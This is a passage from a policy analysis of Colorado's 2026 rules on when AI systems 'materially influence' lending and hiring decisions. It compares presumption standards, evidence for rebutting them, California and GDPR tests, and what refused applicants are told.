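Industry groups had asked for a higher threshold. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, compared Colorado's test unfavourably with California's and wanted a presumption that the law does not cover general-purpose AI tools when a person keeps full authority over the decision. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, wanted a standard based on meaningful human involvement. The law blog Byte Back (2026) judged that Standard 2 would make it easier for businesses to show that they fell outside the law.

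The department then moved towards the industry's position. Its interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2 and kept the presumption, according to Crenshaw's (2026) comments for the US Chamber of Commerce. This brings Colorado closer to California than the statute suggests, because both states now give weight to a reviewer's knowledge, authority and use of other information. The main difference is that a Colorado business must first overcome a presumption.

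The attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November, as Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. Under these rules, the state presumes influence when a system scores, ranks or otherwise assesses someone and the business looks at the output before making its final decision. The passages Staney quotes do not make clear whether the output must still be consistent with the outcome. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about what else the reviewer looked at, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree.

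The rules take effect with the law on 1 January. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups objected to the short timetable at the October hearing. The department had already said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted, but Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind later enforcement.

### Whether agreement justifies a presumption

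The Chamber supported Standard 2 but wanted the consistency condition removed. Crenshaw argues that the condition "conflates correlation with causation" because it covers a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the system on independent grounds. If both are accurate, they will usually agree, so the presumption would apply most often to accurate reviewers using accurate systems.

The Dane County bail trial shows how large this problem can be, although Colorado's law does not cover bail. The judge saw the advice in 948 decisions, and about 716 of them matched it. A presumption based on agreement would have covered all 716, but showing the judge the advice produced a net increase of only about 53 matching decisions, or 7% of the 716.

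The share can be much higher. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, severely biased advice accounted for nearly half of the choices that matched it.

A test of consistency can also miss influence. Suppose the system recommends refusing a $10,000 loan that the officer would otherwise have approved in full, and she lends $5,000 as a compromise. Her decision is not clearly consistent with the recommendation, yet the recommendation halved the loan. A rule without the consistency condition would cover this case, but it would also presume influence where the officer had overruled the system.

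Even so, a presumption is a reasonable way to decide who must produce the evidence. A refused applicant sees only the result, while the lender holds the logs and can run experiments. If the attorney general had to prove an effect on every decision, a lender could protect itself by keeping poor records. Wrongly presuming that a lender is covered also does less harm than wrongly leaving an applicant out. The lender has to explain its decision and offer a human review where commercially reasonable, but the applicant may never learn that a system scored her.

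Crenshaw also argues that the presumption weakens the incentive to have people review decisions. This argument is less persuasive, because a genuine review is the main way to rebut the presumption. A business loses the benefit of a review only if it cannot document the review.

In July, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay supported the statute's definition of material influence and asked the state to clarify that a human "rubber stamp" does not exempt a decision. They also wanted notices to state the weight given to different information and any role humans played in the process. After the October hearing, EPIC said the proposed rules still contained provisions businesses could use to evade responsibility. That concern has some basis, because a reviewer can meet all of Standard 2's conditions and still let the recommendation change her mind.

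### The tests applied to the lender

Suppose the lender keeps its pipeline as it is or adds a loan officer in one of three ways. The table gives the most likely answers, leaving aside the exemptions for fraud prevention and for some financial data:

| Arrangement | Colorado, Standard 1 | Colorado, Standard 2 | California | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone refuses the 170 applicants | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
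| An officer signs every decision without opening the file | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| An officer reads every file, but the recommendation changes 56 of her 1,000 decisions | Applies | Probably does not apply | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| An officer records her decision before the recommendation appears and never changes it | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

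The 56 changed decisions correspond to the 5.6-point effect in Dane County. Under Standard 1, they are too many to call trivial. Under Standard 2, the lender could argue that the files played a significantly larger role. California's test does not depend on the number, so the result would be the same if the recommendation had changed 300 decisions, as long as the officer still analysed the files.

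Colorado's duties apply to individual decisions, so Standard 1 strictly covers only the 56 decisions that the recommendation changed. The lender usually cannot tell which ones they are, so the presumption covers every decision that agreed with the recommendation until the lender produces evidence about that decision.

The presumption fits the first arrangement awkwardly, because no human decision-maker reviews anything. The state would not need the presumption there, since the software's outputs determine the outcome and so meet the statutory definition directly.

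Even then, the lender could try to avoid the law by assessing each component separately. For the 80 applicants whom both the rule and the judge flagged, it could claim that neither output made a difference, although software alone refused them all. A regulator should therefore test the components together, or treat the pipeline's final result as a single output.

Under Standard 1, a documented and consistently applied cut-off, such as a minimum grade average, counts as evidence that the system's output did not matter. Crenshaw wants tools that apply preset human thresholds excluded altogether. The lender's rule is a preset threshold, but it applies to an AI model's score and cannot flag anyone without that score. It should not count as independent evidence, whereas a minimum income that the lender checks against payslips could.

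Nobody can overrule the lender's rule, so by any reasonable reading the lender draws strongly on the fraud score for the 100 applicants the rule flags. If an outside vendor supplied that score, the SCHUFA judgment could make the vendor responsible too.

### Evidence for and against influence

Agreement rates are poor evidence for either side, because an officer can agree with a system without being influenced by it. The most useful record is the officer's provisional decision, made before she sees the recommendation. If she later changes 30 of 1,000 decisions to match the system's recommendations, the record supports the presumption for those 30 and helps to rebut it for the decisions that already matched. Standard 1 names this kind of evidence, which concerns individual applicants, as the law does.

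Hiding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases measures its average effect, but not its effect on a particular applicant. It also needs many cases. With 4,000 applications and agreement rates like Dane County's, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points, so even if the experiment found no effect, the recommendation could still be changing about 27 decisions in every 1,000. Neither proposed standard sets a numerical threshold below which an effect is de minimis.

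For software components, the lender can replace the component's output, rerun the application and see whether the decision changes. If an applicant is still rejected when the fraud score is hidden from both the rule and the judge, that is good evidence that the score did not affect her outcome.

An employer that uses a filter needs different evidence. A recruiter's careful review of the top 50 applications cannot rebut the presumption for the 950 she never saw. Reviewing a random sample of the 950 could show roughly how many suitable people the ranking excluded, but not who they were.

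Logs of which files a reviewer opened, and for how long, are most relevant to Standard 2. They can show that she had the time and information to reach her own view, but not that she did so. An employer that relies on these logs alone could satisfy the rule even if its reviewers followed the system in every close case.

Standard 2 also requires comparing how large a role each factor played, and the comparison may have no single correct answer. The lender's rule accounts for 12%, 35% or 59% of refusals, depending on how an analyst calculates its share. Comparing an AI score with the rest of a file raises the same difficulty, so a regulator should ask a business to state and justify its measure.

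### What a refused applicant is told

Once the law applies, the business must describe the system's role to anyone who receives an adverse outcome. The August draft gives sample wording, such as a statement that an automated system was the "sole basis" for a decision or that an employee reviewed the result. The Colorado Department of Law also proposed treating a business as noncompliant if it cannot explain how the system materially influenced the decision. Under this proposal, a lender could not defend itself by saying its pipeline was too complicated to analyse.

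Some of the sample wording could still mislead. In one example, an employer tells a rejected candidate that the system's score and the interviewers' scores had equal weight. Suppose the interviewers give everyone between 70 and 74 points, while the system's scores range from 20 to 95. If the system's scores for two candidates differ by more than four points, the system alone determines which ranks higher. The employer's statement would be true, but the system would have far more influence than equal weights suggest.

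A statement that a loan officer reviewed the application has the same weakness, because it is true whether the officer studied the file or glanced at it. In a comment on the interim draft, published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill proposes that businesses give reasons showing how the output contributed to the particular decision, and that they record what the reviewer considered at the time. Both would help an applicant challenge a refusal, and the record would also help an honest lender rebut the presumption.

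People refused loans may learn less than other applicants. The statute lets a lender use the notice that federal credit law already requires, if it also meets Colorado's requirements. But in the August draft's example of a refused personal loan, the lender only has to add an explanation of the applicant's rights and instructions for obtaining details such as the system's name and version. The example does not require the lender to describe the system's role.
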